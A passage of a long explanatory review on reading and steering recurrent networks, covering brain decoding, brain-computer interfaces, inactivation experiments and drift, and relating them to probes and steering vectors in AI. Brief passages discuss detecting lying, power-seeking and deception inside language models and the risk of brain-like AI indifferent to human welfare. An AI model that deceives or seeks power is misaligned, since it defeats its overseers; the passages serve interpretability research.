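# Reading and steering recurrent neural networks: what brain decoding and brain stimulation show

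## Population activity, recurrence and the argument from neuroscience

Neural decoding means estimating what a person or animal perceives, remembers or intends from recordings of neurons. In neural stimulation, an experimenter makes neurons fire, or silences them, and observes the effect on perception and behaviour. Neuroscientists have done both for decades. Decoders now let some paralysed people move cursors and robotic arms by attempting to move, and much of the field's evidence about cause and effect comes from stimulation experiments. More recently, AI researchers have begun to do both with artificial neural networks. They fit small functions that estimate what a network's internal numbers represent, and they change those numbers to change what the network does.

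Most AI work on reading and steering networks concerns transformers, the design behind today's large language models. The brain is a recurrent network, meaning that its present state depends on its own previous state as well as on new input. Some researchers expect future AI to resemble the brain more closely than transformers do. If they are right, AI researchers may be able to learn from brain research, which is the longest record of reading and steering a recurrent network. How useful that record is for AI depends on how the tools for reading and steering the brain work, including what they measure.

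### From spikes to a point in space

Neurons signal mostly by spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond and hardly vary in size. The number and timing of spikes do vary, so researchers usually summarize a neuron's activity by its firing rate: a neuron that fires 6 spikes in 200 milliseconds has a rate of 30 spikes per second over that window. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, describe the standard method of smoothing each train of spikes with a sliding window and then averaging over repeated trials. Averaging removes noise, but also real differences between trials. A brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that records brain activity and decodes it into commands or speech, cannot average over repeated trials because its user needs an immediate response, such as the movement of a cursor.

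Electrodes pick up spikes as small voltage fluctuations in the fluid around the cells. Software filters the signal, marks each time the voltage crosses a threshold, and groups the resulting waveforms by shape, on the assumption that spikes of the same shape come from the same neuron. An electrode array records at many places at once. The Utah array is a chip a few millimetres wide with about a hundred needles, and a Neuropixels probe has hundreds of recording sites along a shank thinner than a hair. The grouping is error-prone, but Bayones and colleagues point out that the pooled spikes of all the cells near each electrode often give much the same picture of the population as carefully sorted ones.

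Calcium imaging records neurons with a microscope instead of electrodes. Calcium flows into a neuron when it spikes, and researchers can give neurons a protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium, so a video of the tissue shows which cells have just been active. The glow rises and fades far more slowly than a spike, which makes the timing less precise, but imaging can record far more cells than electrodes can. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, cite a recording of up to a million neurons at once in mice. They estimate that the number of neurons in the largest recordings doubles every 1.6 years for imaging and every 5.2 years for electrodes.

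Population activity is the list of many neurons' firing rates at one moment. If three neurons fire at 12, 3 and 40 spikes per second, the list is (12, 3, 40), which gives the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per neuron. For *n* neurons the space has *n* dimensions, and distances and angles work as they do in three. As the firing rates change over time, the point traces a trajectory.

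Single neurons in the higher areas of the brain are often hard to interpret, because each responds to a mixture of things and may change its response mid-trial. The trajectory of a population's activity can be simpler. Bayones and colleagues recount an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2018) in which monkeys had to wait a set interval before moving. Individual neurons in the medial frontal cortex had varied firing profiles, which stretched or shrank with the interval. But the population's activity, viewed along the right axes, followed the same path for long and short intervals, only at different speeds.

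The activity of different neurons also tends to rise and fall together, so the point stays within part of the space. In the motor cortex, the activity relevant to a task typically varies along a few to a dozen dimensions, even when the recording covers many more neurons. The limited region of activity patterns that a network produces on its own is called its activity manifold. Bayones and colleagues use "manifold" more narrowly, requiring evidence that the region has a reproducible shape and constrains what the circuit does. They call a flat region found by a linear method a subspace.

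### Recurrence, decoders and perturbations

Write *x*(*t*) for the network's state at step *t*, the vector of activity that it carries forward, and *u*(*t*) for the input that arrives at that step. A recurrent network is then any system of the form

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*x*(*t*), *u*(*t*)).

The function *f* represents the combined effect of all the connections. The simplest useful case has one unit and the rule *x*(*t*+1) = 0.9*x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*). After a single input of 1, the state is 1, then 0.9, then 0.81, and so on, so the unit keeps a fading memory of an input that is no longer present. Brain activity changes continuously, so the equation approximates it in small time steps.

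A decoder is a function fitted to estimate something of interest from activity. The linear kind is

*y* = *Wx* + *b*,

where *W* is a table of weights and *b* a constant offset. To decode the two components of a cursor's velocity from 96 electrodes, *W* needs two rows of 96 weights. With the three neurons above, weights of 0.5, −1 and 0.1 and an offset of −2, the estimate is 6 − 3 + 4 − 2 = 5. The weights come from data: the experimenter records activity while the true value of *y* is known, and a computer finds the *W* and *b* that make the errors smallest.

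A perturbation is any change imposed on the activity from outside. It replaces *x* with

*x* + *d*,

where *d* is another vector of length *n*. The effect on a linear decoder is immediate and easy to compute, since *W*(*x* + *d*) + *b* = *y* + *Wd*. If *Wd* is zero, the decoder's output stays where it was, however large the push. The effect on the network itself takes longer to play out. One step later the perturbed state differs from the unperturbed one by *f*(*x* + *d*, *u*) − *f*(*x*, *u*), and that difference goes through *f* again at the next step, and the next. Whether it fades, lasts or grows is a fact about *f*, and nobody can work it out from *d* alone.

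In a living brain, experimenters produce *d* with tools such as microstimulation (small current pulses through an electrode) or optogenetics (genetically making chosen neurons light-sensitive, then exciting or silencing them with light). They set the current or the light, and *d* is the resulting change in firing. In software, a programmer can specify *d* directly and add it.

A steering vector is a fixed direction *v* that a researcher multiplies by some strength *α* and adds to an artificial network's activations to change its behaviour. This is the perturbation above, with *d* = *αv*. A linear probe, likewise, computes *Wx* + *b* from a network's activations. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a statement is true, the probe usually then converts the result into a probability, but it reads the activity in the same way. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural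 Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) states that a probe is what interpretability researchers call a decoding model. A table by Mineault and colleagues of parallel methods in the two fields matches neural decoding with probes, and microstimulation and optogenetics with steering.

Researchers in both fields want to combine reading with steering because a decoder alone proves little. It can find information about *y* in *x* even if the network never uses it. He and colleagues warn that a decoder may pick up something merely correlated with its target, and that a very flexible one may carry out a computation that no later stage of the network performs. Changing the activity and observing the behaviour tests whether the network uses the information. However, a change that produces a behaviour shows only one sufficient cause, and the network may produce the same behaviour in other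 ways.

### Four kinds of recurrent network

The equation *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*x*(*t*), *u*(*t*)) describes systems that otherwise have little in common. In the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, *f* is the combined effect of connections within and between areas. Nobody knows *f* in full, it changes as the animal learns, and experimenters see only a noisy sample of *x*. Nonlinear recurrent networks are the classic artificial example. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous state and the input and passes it through a curve that flattens at the ends, as in *x*(*t*+1) = tanh(*Ax*(*t*) + *Bu*(*t*)). Neuroscientists train these networks on laboratory tasks as models of cortex, and some game-playing agents contain similar networks. One of the cortical models reproduced the stretching in the monkeys' interval task, with the size of a cue setting the speed. State-space models, such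 as Mamba, are language models that carry a fixed-size state from one token (a word or piece of a word) to the next. Within a layer, the update for a given input only multiplies the old state by a matrix and adds a vector. Looped transformers apply the same layers several times before giving an output, so their *t* counts passes through the layers rather than moments in time.

A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, which *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) calls "recurrence in depth". Each pass updates every position in the text at once, as *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) notes, so a pass need not correspond to one step of the problem. Many designs also have ordinary layers before and after the loop. According to *LoopCD* (2026), the model Huginn-0125 has two layers before the loop, four inside it and two after, and runs the loop 32 times,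 so eight layers of parameters give an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Some looped models receive the original input again at every pass, while others receive it only at the start. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) also describes small looped networks built for puzzles and a line of models that keep looping until the state stops changing.

For anyone who wants to push on the state, one mathematical difference among these systems matters a great deal. The update in a state-space layer is an affine recurrence:

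*x*(*t*+1) = *A*(*u*)*x*(*t*) + *c*(*u*).

Adding *d* to the state shifts the next state by *A*(*u*)*d* for the same inputs, whatever *x* was. In the one-unit memory above, a push of 0.1 always becomes 0.09 after one step and 0.081 after two. The other three systems have a state-dependent recurrence, in which the response to a small change depends on the network's current state. For example, in a single unit with the rule *x*(*t*+1) = tanh(3*x*(*t*)), a push of 0.1 from a state of 0 moves the next state by 0.29, but the same push from 0.9 moves it by 0.004, because the curve is nearly flat there. A whole state-space model is not affine, because there are nonlinear steps between its layers and a push in a low layer changes the input to the layers above.

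### What "brain-like AI" means

The term comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who calls it "brain-like AGI" (artificial general intelligence). *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!* describes a hypothetical future algorithm that uses principles of learning and cognition similar to the human brain's, whether engineers copy those principles from biology or discover them independently. The central principle is a yet-to-be-invented form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which the system learns a model of the world, uses it to predict the results of its plans, and favours the plans it expects to bring more reward.

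Byrnes describes the anatomy behind this in an essay in the magazine Asterisk. The essay divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts with almost no useful knowledge. The steering subsystem, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely hardwired and supplies the rewards. (This "steering" is unrelated to steering vectors.) Byrnes expects an AI designed the same way to keep learning for as long as it runs.

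So "brain-like" describes how a system learns. A brain-like system does not need artificial spikes or special chips, and it would not necessarily have human values. Programmers could use anything in place of the brain's innate drives, and Byrnes argues that a wrong choice would yield a system callously indifferent to human welfare. Large language models are not brain-like in this sense because, in Byrnes's account, their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human text, which makes them a different class of algorithm. The definition does not include recurrence either, but recurrence is relevant because an agent has to carry some state forward to keep track of its surroundings and plans from one moment to the next.

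### The argument from precedent

A sceptic might suspect that probes and steering vectors succeed only because of the transformer's architecture and would fail on a recurrent system without it, which is a reason to look at evidence from the brain. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, so *h* becomes *h* + *g*(*h*). If a researcher adds *d* to the stream, the next layer receives *d* unchanged, along with *g*'s output for the altered input. An added direction therefore has a direct route to the output, and a direction that means something at one layer has a fair chance of meaning much the same a few layers later. Mineault and colleagues attribute the surprising power of linear steering to the large amount of linear structure in modern transformers.

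The brain looks like a counterexample. Set out in premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Brains are recurrent, nobody designed their internal codes, and they have no residual stream.
2. Researchers have nonetheless partly read brains with fitted decoders, and partly steered them with electrical and optical stimulation.
3. Brain-like AI would share the features in premise 1. It would be recurrent, its codes would come from learning and not from a designer, and it might well lack a residual stream.
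4. Whatever made the brain partly readable and steerable would also be present in brain-like AI.
5. So similar tools should work, at least in part, on brain-like AI.

Looped transformers fit the third premise badly, since their layers are transformer layers and they keep the residual stream.

The argument in this form combines points from several writers, who compare AI with neuroscience for different purposes and mostly have today's models in mind. The best-known statement of the comparison is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay published in April 2025 by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei repeats his colleague Chris Olah's remark that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", and hopes for an "MRI for AI" that would reveal tendencies to lie or to seek power. The essay also compares intervening in a model to zapping a precise part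 of someone's brain. Its example is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's language model in which researchers amplified the internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, after which the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei invites neuroscientists to join the work because data are much easier to collect from artificial networks than from biological ones. The essay uses the brain as an analogy, and its argument does not depend on the brain being recurrent.

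He and colleagues come closer to arguing from experience. Relating a huge network's internal structure to its behaviour is daunting, they write, but not new, because neuroscientists and cognitive scientists have worked on the same problem for decades. The lesson they draw from that work is mostly about method. They adopt the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Interpretability research, they observe, has concentrated on the parts. To study deception in a language model, they would first define which behaviour counts as deceptive, then look for internal representations that separate honest from deceptive cases, and then trace the components responsible.

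Mineault and colleagues survey ways in which neuroscience might make AI safer. They note that some of the most powerful tools in neuroscience are designed to analyse recurrent systems that evolve over time, and that transformers have no natural state for those tools to analyse. They suggest trying the tools on state-space models and on newer versions of the LSTM, a nonlinear recurrent network from the 1990s. Byrnes, whose idea of brain-like AI the argument borrows, is much less hopeful about interpretability.

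## How decoders turn brain activity into movement and speech

The second premise of the argument from precedent is that researchers have partly read brains with fitted decoders. The evidence for this comes mostly from studies of the motor cortex. The earliest motor cortex decoder is simple enough to work through by hand, and later ones keep much of its structure.

### From preferred directions to fitted weights

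Many neurons in the arm area of the motor cortex fire at different rates for different directions of reach. *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* (2025) describes the experiments that established this. A monkey moved a handle from the centre of a circle to one of eight lights around it while the experimenters recorded single cells. In about 75% of the cells that were active during movement, firing varied in an orderly way with direction. Each cell fired most for one direction, its preferred direction, and progressively less for directions farther away. *Functional architecture of M1 cells encoding movement direction* gives the usual model of this curve, a cosine:

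rate = *b* + *k* cos(*θ* − *p*).

Here *b* is the cell's baseline firing rate, *θ* is the direction of movement, *p* is the cell's preferred direction, and *k* is how much the firing rate rises when the movement is in that direction.

A single cell is a poor guide to direction. If it fires halfway between its baseline and its peak, the arm may be moving 60 degrees to either side of the cell's preferred direction, the one for which it fires most, and noise blurs the estimate further. Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal population coding of movement direction*, therefore combined many cells. They represented each cell as an arrow along its preferred direction, scaled by the change in its firing, and added the arrows. The sum, called the population vector, pointed in the direction the arm moved.

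Suppose three neurons have preferred directions of 0, 120 and 240 degrees. The first fires 10 spikes per second above its baseline, and the other two fire 5 below theirs. The first contributes the arrow (10, 0). A neuron below its baseline contributes an arrow pointing away from its preferred direction, so the second contributes −5 × (−0.5, 0.87), or about (2.5, −4.3), and the third contributes about (2.5, 4.3). The second coordinates cancel, so the sum is (15, 0), which points to 0 degrees.

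The population vector is a linear decoder of the form *y* = *Wx* + *b*, where each neuron's column of *W* is its preferred direction. Because each neuron's weights depend on that neuron alone, the estimate can be skewed when more neurons prefer some directions than others. If two neurons prefer 0 degrees, a third prefers 90, and the arm moves at 45, all three might fire 7 spikes per second above baseline. The weighted sum of their preferred directions is then (14, 7), which points to 27 degrees. The method can also fail outside the motor cortex. In the recordings analysed in *Population coding in mouse visual cortex*, most neurons responded to two opposite directions of motion, so their arrows largely cancelled, and the population vector did much worse than more complex decoders.

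Linear regression avoids the first problem by choosing all the weights together. In the example with the crowded directions, it could halve the weights of the two neurons that prefer 0 degrees and recover the right answer. Ridge regression, a common variant, finds the weights that minimize

(sum of squared errors) + *λ* × (sum of squared weights).

The second term, the penalty, matters because nearby electrodes often pick up nearly the same activity. Ordinary regression may give one electrode a weight of 50 and its neighbour −49, which fits the training data well but magnifies any later difference between their signals. Weights this large would increase the penalty by more than they reduce the error, so regression with the penalty avoids them.

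Decoding does not require a correct theory of what the neurons are doing, only a dependable relation between their firing and movement. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* disputes that motor neurons are best understood through their tuning to direction, but its population-vector analysis still uses each neuron's preferred direction.

### The Kalman filter and ReFIT

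Hands do not jump from one velocity to another, and a decoder can use that fact. The Kalman filter, for years the standard tool for controlling cursors and prosthetic limbs, combines a prediction of the movement with the latest recording. Write *z*(*t*) for the movement at step *t*, usually position and velocity, and keep *x*(*t*) for the population activity. The model has two equations:

*z*(*t*) = *Mz*(*t*−1) + noise

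*x*(*t*) = *Cz*(*t*) + noise.

The first equation describes how movement continues from one step to the next. The second relates movement to firing, with a constant added to *z* to cover the neurons' baseline rates. Vaskov, Irwin and colleagues (2018), in *Cortical Decoding of Individual Finger Group Motions Using ReFIT Kalman Filter*, fitted such a model to monkeys' finger movements in 50-millisecond steps. Their *M* computed each new position from the old position and the velocity, and for the index finger it multiplied velocity by about 0.86 at every step.

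At each step the filter first predicts and then updates. The prediction is *z*⁻ = *M* times the last estimate. The filter also predicts how uncertain it is, *P*⁻ = *MPM*ᵀ + *R*, where *P* is the uncertainty after the last step and *R* is the size of the noise in the movement equation. It then corrects the prediction with the new recording:

new estimate = *z*⁻ + *K*(*x* − *Cz*⁻), where *K* = *P*⁻*C*ᵀ(*CP*⁻*C*ᵀ + *Q*)⁻¹.

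The bracketed term *x* − *Cz*⁻ is the difference between the recorded and expected activity. *Q* is the size of the noise in the neurons, and *K*, the Kalman gain, sets how far the recording moves the estimate. After the correction, the uncertainty shrinks to (*I* − *KC*)*P*⁻, where *I* is the identity matrix.

An example with one neuron and only velocity to estimate shows the effect. Suppose the last estimate was 1 and the filter predicts that velocity will fall to 0.8. The neuron fires 20 spikes per second above baseline for each unit of velocity, so the predicted rate is 16 above baseline. The recorded rate is 24 above baseline, which on its own would imply a velocity of 1.2. If *P*⁻ is 0.04 and *Q* is 16, the gain is 0.025 and the new estimate is 0.8 + 0.025 × 8 = 1.0, halfway between 0.8 and 1.2. With a noisier neuron, where *Q* is 144, the gain drops to 0.005 and the new estimate is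 0.84.

The filter is itself a small recurrent system, because each estimate depends on the previous one. Once the gain becomes constant, the filter's update is an affine recurrence like the one in a state-space layer.

Fitting the filter is harder for live use than for analysing a finished recording. The first training data come from real or attempted movements, without feedback from the decoder. Once the decoder runs, the user sees its mistakes and reacts to them. As *Human motor decoding from neural signals* points out, users may even change what they imagine in order to learn the decoder, which changes the activity. Training on data from actual use would be better, but then nobody can measure the path the user intended, because the cursor's path includes the decoder's errors.

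ReFIT (recalibrated feedback intention-trained), which Gilja, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2012) introduced in *A High-Performance Neural Prosthesis Enabled by Control Algorithm Design*, assumes that the user always wants to move towards the target. In Vaskov and colleagues' version, a monkey did about 300 trials with its fingers, which the experimenters used to fit a first Kalman filter, and then about 200 trials under brain control. The experimenters took the velocities that the first filter had decoded, reversed any that pointed away from the target, and set any that occurred inside the target to zero. They then refitted *C* to these corrected velocities. The new filter also treats the position on the screen as known exactly, because the user can see it. ReFIT needs the target's location only in training.

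Stanford Bio-X, an institute at Gilja and colleagues' university, reported that ReFIT doubled the performance of existing algorithms for moving a cursor. The gain for finger movements was smaller. Vaskov and colleagues found that ReFIT raised the bit rate, a measure of how quickly the monkeys hit targets, adjusted for difficulty, by 31% in one animal and 35% in the other. Much of the improvement came from better stopping, because the monkeys spent 46% of each trial overshooting the target and circling back with the first filter, and ReFIT cut that share by more than a quarter.

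In the same experiments, how accurately a decoder predicted recorded movements on a given day did not correlate significantly with how well the monkey performed using it, and other groups have reported the same. Accuracy on a stored recording doesn't measure how the user responds to the decoder's errors.

### What nonlinear decoders add

A linear decoder responds to a given change in firing in the same way whether the hand is moving fast or holding still, which is a limitation. In *Investigating the benefits of artificial neural networks over linear approaches*, Temmar, Willsey and colleagues (2025) recorded from the hand area of the motor cortex in two monkeys, N and W. The monkeys bent the index finger, and the other three fingers as a group, to match targets on a virtual hand. The decoders used the last 150 milliseconds of activity from 96 electrodes to estimate how fast each finger group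 was moving.

On stored recordings from monkey N, a small feedforward network had 29% less squared error than ridge regression, and an LSTM (a recurrent network) had 35% less. In monkey W, whose behaviour was less consistent, the reductions were only 8% and 10%. The velocities predicted by ridge regression roughly followed a bell curve, and were too low during quick movements and too high when the fingers were meant to be still. Both networks produced more fast movement and more near-zero velocities, as real fingers do. In monkey W, though, the networks had slightly larger errors than ridge regression during slow movement.

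The network also outperformed the Kalman filter in real-time control. With ReFIT applied to both decoders, monkey N reached the targets 34% sooner with the network and monkey W 43% sooner, although monkey W never used the two decoders on the same day. The network was no better at avoiding overshoots, but monkey N corrected them faster with it. An earlier study of the same two monkeys, *Real-time brain-machine interface in non-human primates achieves high-velocity prosthetic finger movements* (Willsey, Nason-Tomaszewski and colleagues, 2022), measured 2.29 bits per second for monkey N with the ReFIT network and 1.41 with the ReFIT Kalman filter.

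Neural network training starts from random weights, so the same data can produce different decoders. Temmar and colleagues trained 100 copies of the feedforward network on identical data. Without two standard techniques, dropout and batch normalization, the spread of the copies' predictions was 189% larger in monkey N and 124% larger in monkey W. With both techniques, monkey N controlled the virtual hand about equally well using five different copies.

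In a harder test, monkey N did the same finger movements on five days under four conditions: normal, with springs resisting the fingers, with the wrist bent by 23 degrees, and with both changes at once. The movements stayed similar, but the brain activity behind them changed. When decoders were trained in one condition and tested in another, their squared error was higher than when they were trained and tested in the same condition, by 12% for ridge regression, 20% for the feedforward network and 25% for the LSTM. Error rose more for the networks because they had fitted details specific to their training condition more closely. They still made smaller errors in an unfamiliar condition than ridge regression made in a familiar one.

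Training on all four conditions restored most of the lost performance, even with the same total amount of data. With four times the data, the decoders roughly matched those trained for a single condition. Temmar and colleagues acknowledge that this success is limited, because the decoders were tested only on conditions included in their training. The comparison also used stored recordings from one monkey, so nobody knows how much the animal could have compensated by watching the virtual hand.

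### From activity to sentences

Speech decoders first use a neural network to turn brain activity into probabilities for phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and then use a language model to turn those probabilities into words. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive test of such a system so far. The participant, T15, is a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. When he joined the trial in 2023, he was 45, paralysed, and able to produce only severely slurred speech. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech.

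Every 20 milliseconds, each of the 256 electrodes supplies two numbers, a count of spikes and a measure of electrical power in the frequency range of spikes. Every 80 milliseconds, the network uses these to produce probabilities for 39 English phonemes, for silence, and for a "blank" that means no new sound. Nobody can tell exactly when a man who cannot speak clearly is attempting a particular sound, so the researchers cannot train the network in the usual way, by labeling each moment with its phoneme. They use a training rule called connectionist temporal classification, which needs only the sentence as a label because it adds up the probabilities of every timing that would give the right sequence of phonemes.

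A language model then searches a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words for the most likely sequence, and at the end of the sentence a large language model rescores the best candidates. If the network gives "b" and "p" similar probabilities, the language model will favour "pill" over "bill" after "take your". The drawback is that the system's mistakes are also likely to be fluent. For example, the system produced "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which T15 rated "mostly correct".

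For most of the study, the phoneme decoder was a five-layer recurrent network. On day 600 after surgery, the researchers replaced it with a more accurate transformer.

At first, T15 could use the system only when a researcher came to connect it. From day 281 his caregivers could connect it, and his average use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours a day. Over nearly two years he used it for more than 3,800 hours at home and produced 183,060 sentences, almost two million words, at an average of 56 words per minute. With his previous methods, a head-controlled mouse and interpreters who knew his speech well, he communicated at between 6 and 7 words per minute. He also controlled a cursor through the same electrodes, and he kept a full-time job.

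Reported accuracy depends on how the researchers measured it. When T15 repeated sentences shown on a screen, the transformer decoder got 99.2% of words right. He usually preferred to mouth words silently, which was less tiring and faster. In the screen tests, the decoder was 96.5% accurate at about 50 words per minute when he mouthed the words, and more than 99% accurate at about 31 when he used his voice. Everyday conversation had no script, so T15 rated the sentences himself. He marked 53% as completely correct, corrected another 13% on the screen, and rated 26% mostly correct, by which he meant that about two-thirds or more of the words were right. Card and colleagues combine these to report 92% as at least mostly correct. Some of his utterances ran several sentences together, which made a perfect score less likely.

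The decoder stayed accurate because the researchers kept retraining it. Before each session, they trained it on all the earlier labelled data, and T15 could begin the day by reading up to 20 prompted sentences. Once he had produced five or six new sentences, the software created a small correction specific to that day and began to adjust the network in the background. Each training batch mixed data from the current day with data from three earlier days picked at random. The software set aside about a third of the new sentences for testing and kept an update only if it improved performance on them. The signals also remained usable, and more than 90% of the electrodes on each array could still detect spikes after 19 months. Decoders without such updates lose accuracy over days, and some newer methods restore it without labels.

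Almost all of this required T15's cooperation. The labels came from sentences he had read out or confirmed as correct, and he knew that his ratings would be used for training. He was trying to be understood, and when the decoder failed he could correct the text or change how he attempted to speak. ReFIT depends even more clearly on cooperation, because a user who deliberately steered away from the target would produce training data with reversed labels.

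The decoders also read activity closely tied to muscle movement. A velocity or a phoneme describes what a body part is about to do, and experimenters know what the target or the sentence on the screen was. T15's decoder recovers the words he is trying to say, but not his reasons for saying them or what he decided to leave out.

### How far decoding reaches into inner speech

Decoding imagined speech tests how closely the brain signal must be tied to muscle movement. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) studied imagined speech in four people with electrodes in the motor cortex, including T15. When participants imagined saying one of seven words, a simple classifier could often identify the word. For one woman, T12, it was correct 73% of the time when she imagined the movements of speaking and 98% when she attempted to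 speak aloud, compared with 14% by chance.

The activity for an imagined word resembled the activity for the same word attempted, but on a smaller scale. The two also differed along what Kunz and colleagues call the motor-intent dimension, which is the line between the average activity for all the attempted words and the average for all the imagined ones. Position along this line helped to separate attempted from inner speech. When they removed this dimension from the data, the classifier could still identify the words about as well but more often confused an attempted word with an imagined one.

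Three participants then imagined whole sentences while a decoder worked in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, it got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong. Two of the participants also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and the error rate was between 26% and 54%. These error rates are far higher than those for attempted speech, although the decoders were trained on at most an hour of inner-speech recordings, along with older recordings of attempted speech.

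The participants in those tests were cooperating, so Kunz and colleagues gave T12 a memory task to find out whether a decoder could also pick up inner speech that nobody had asked for. She saw three arrows and then had to move a joystick in those directions in the same order, which many people would do by repeating something like "up, right, up" to themselves. The researchers could decode all three directions from activity in one speech area better than chance. They could not do this when she had only one arrow to remember, or when she copied a drawn line that required the same movements, so planning the hand movements could not explain the result. The signal was stronger when they told her to remember the arrows as words instead of as a picture. A second participant showed a similar but weaker effect.

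In another task, T15 and this second participant counted coloured shapes on a screen. A decoder restricted to number words produced numbers that tended to rise during the task, as expected if the participants were counting silently. But the decoders largely failed on open-ended thought. They produced more words when researchers asked participants to think of something verbal, such as a favourite film quotation, than when participants tried to clear their minds, though most of the output was gibberish.

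Decoding in these experiments went beyond attempted movement to imagined speech, but the activity it picked up resembled attempted speech and came from a part of the brain that controls speaking. Decoding worked best when people deliberately put the content into words. The researchers also found two ways to keep inner speech private. They trained one decoder to treat imagined sentences as silence, which worked on stored recordings but still needs to be tested in real time. Another decoder ignored everything until the user imagined a particular keyword, and with T12 it handled the keyword correctly in 98.75% of trials.

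### Decodable does not mean used

T15's decoder works whether the activity under his electrodes causes his attempts to speak or only accompanies them. The distinction matters a great deal to anyone who wants to change what a network does, and an experiment on monkeys' decisions shows that activity can accompany a decision without causing it.

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) trained two monkeys to judge which way a pattern was moving and to report the answer by looking at one of two targets. They studied two areas of cortex, the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to visual motion, and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP). Neurons in LIP gradually raise or lower their firing as evidence for a choice builds up, which had led many researchers to think the area helps make the decision.

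Choice probability measures how well a neuron's firing predicts the monkey's choice across trials with exactly the same motion. It is the chance that the neuron fired more on a random trial with one choice than on a random trial with the other. A value of 0.5 means that its firing carries no information about the choice. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, so anyone using a decoder to look for the decision would have picked LIP.

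They then injected muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing, into one area at a time. Silencing part of MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%. Performance recovered when the pattern moved to a part of the visual field that the silenced neurons did not cover. Silencing LIP, in 21 sessions, reduced sensitivity by 3.7%, which was not statistically significant, and produced no bias towards either target. The drug had clearly worked, because nearby electrodes recorded little or no firing and it affected a second task, in which the monkeys were free to look at either of two remembered targets. They chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area less often, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate.

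Ranking the two areas by how well their neurons predicted the choice would therefore have put them in the wrong order. Katz and colleagues suggest that the decision signal in LIP may be feedback from elsewhere or a product of long training, or that LIP may contribute alongside other areas that can support the decision without it.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, found evidence for that last possibility. They silenced about one and a half times as much tissue in four monkeys and analyzed the first 100 trials separately. All four animals became biased against the target on the side opposite the silenced area. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and had almost disappeared by trial 500, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it was also weaker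 in later sessions. Other neurons had presumably taken over, but the experiment does not show which ones.

The disagreement is not fully settled. Katz and colleagues found no sign of compensation within or across sessions, and Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier injections missed too many of the relevant neurons. The two tasks also differed in ways that may have made LIP less important in the first. Still, the later result limits what we can conclude from the earlier one. A brain area may contribute to a decision without being necessary for it, so finding no effect after silencing it does not show that the brain doesn't use its activity. Deleting a direction from an artificial network's activations leaves some of the same doubt. A network with fixed weights cannot relearn the task over several hundred trials, but other parts of it may already contain the same information.

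## How neural codes drift and how decoders are kept working

A decoder with fixed weights gets worse over days and weeks, which is why Card and colleagues kept retraining T15's speech decoder. The electrodes may start to pick up different cells because the array has shifted in the tissue or some contacts have degraded. Or the same cells may fire differently for the same movement or stimulus. When this happens gradually and behaviour stays the same, neuroscientists call it representational drift. Better hardware could keep electrodes next to the same cells, but it would not stop this drift.

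### How fast a decoder goes stale

Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, measured the decline in T5, a man with a spinal cord injury who controlled a cursor through 192 electrodes in the hand area of his motor cortex. They looked for two kinds of change across 73 sessions recorded over five years.

The simpler kind is a shift in an electrode's baseline firing rate. It adds a constant to a linear decoder's output whatever the user intends, so the cursor pulls to one side. After one to two weeks this false push was typically 0.79 times as strong as T5's own hardest push, which makes control almost impossible. It is easy to correct, though, by subtracting the new average rates. In one example session, doing so raised R², the share of the variation in intended movement that the decoder accounts for,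 from −0.21 to 0.23. (A negative value is worse than always guessing the average.)

Changes in preferred direction harm decoding more, because the weights *W* no longer fit. In another session, the old decoder scored about zero even with corrected averages, while a newly fitted one scored 0.53. The weights of decoders fitted one to two weeks apart typically differed by an angle of 71 degrees. Those of decoders fitted to different parts of the same session differed by 41 degrees, so part of the 71 degrees reflects noise in the fitting or changes within a day.

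Wilson and colleagues counted voltage crossings at each electrode without following individual cells, so their figures don't separate lost cells from drifting ones. Telling them apart requires experiments that can recognise the same neuron weeks later.

### The same cells with a different code

In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) imaged neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of five mice almost daily for about a month. The mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze in which white or black walls at the start indicated whether to turn left or right for a reward. They already chose the correct turn almost every time. Software matched each cell to its image on other days, and the experimenters checked the matches by eye. The area mattered for the task, since silencing it in a separate group of mice cut correct choices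 from about 85% to just above chance.

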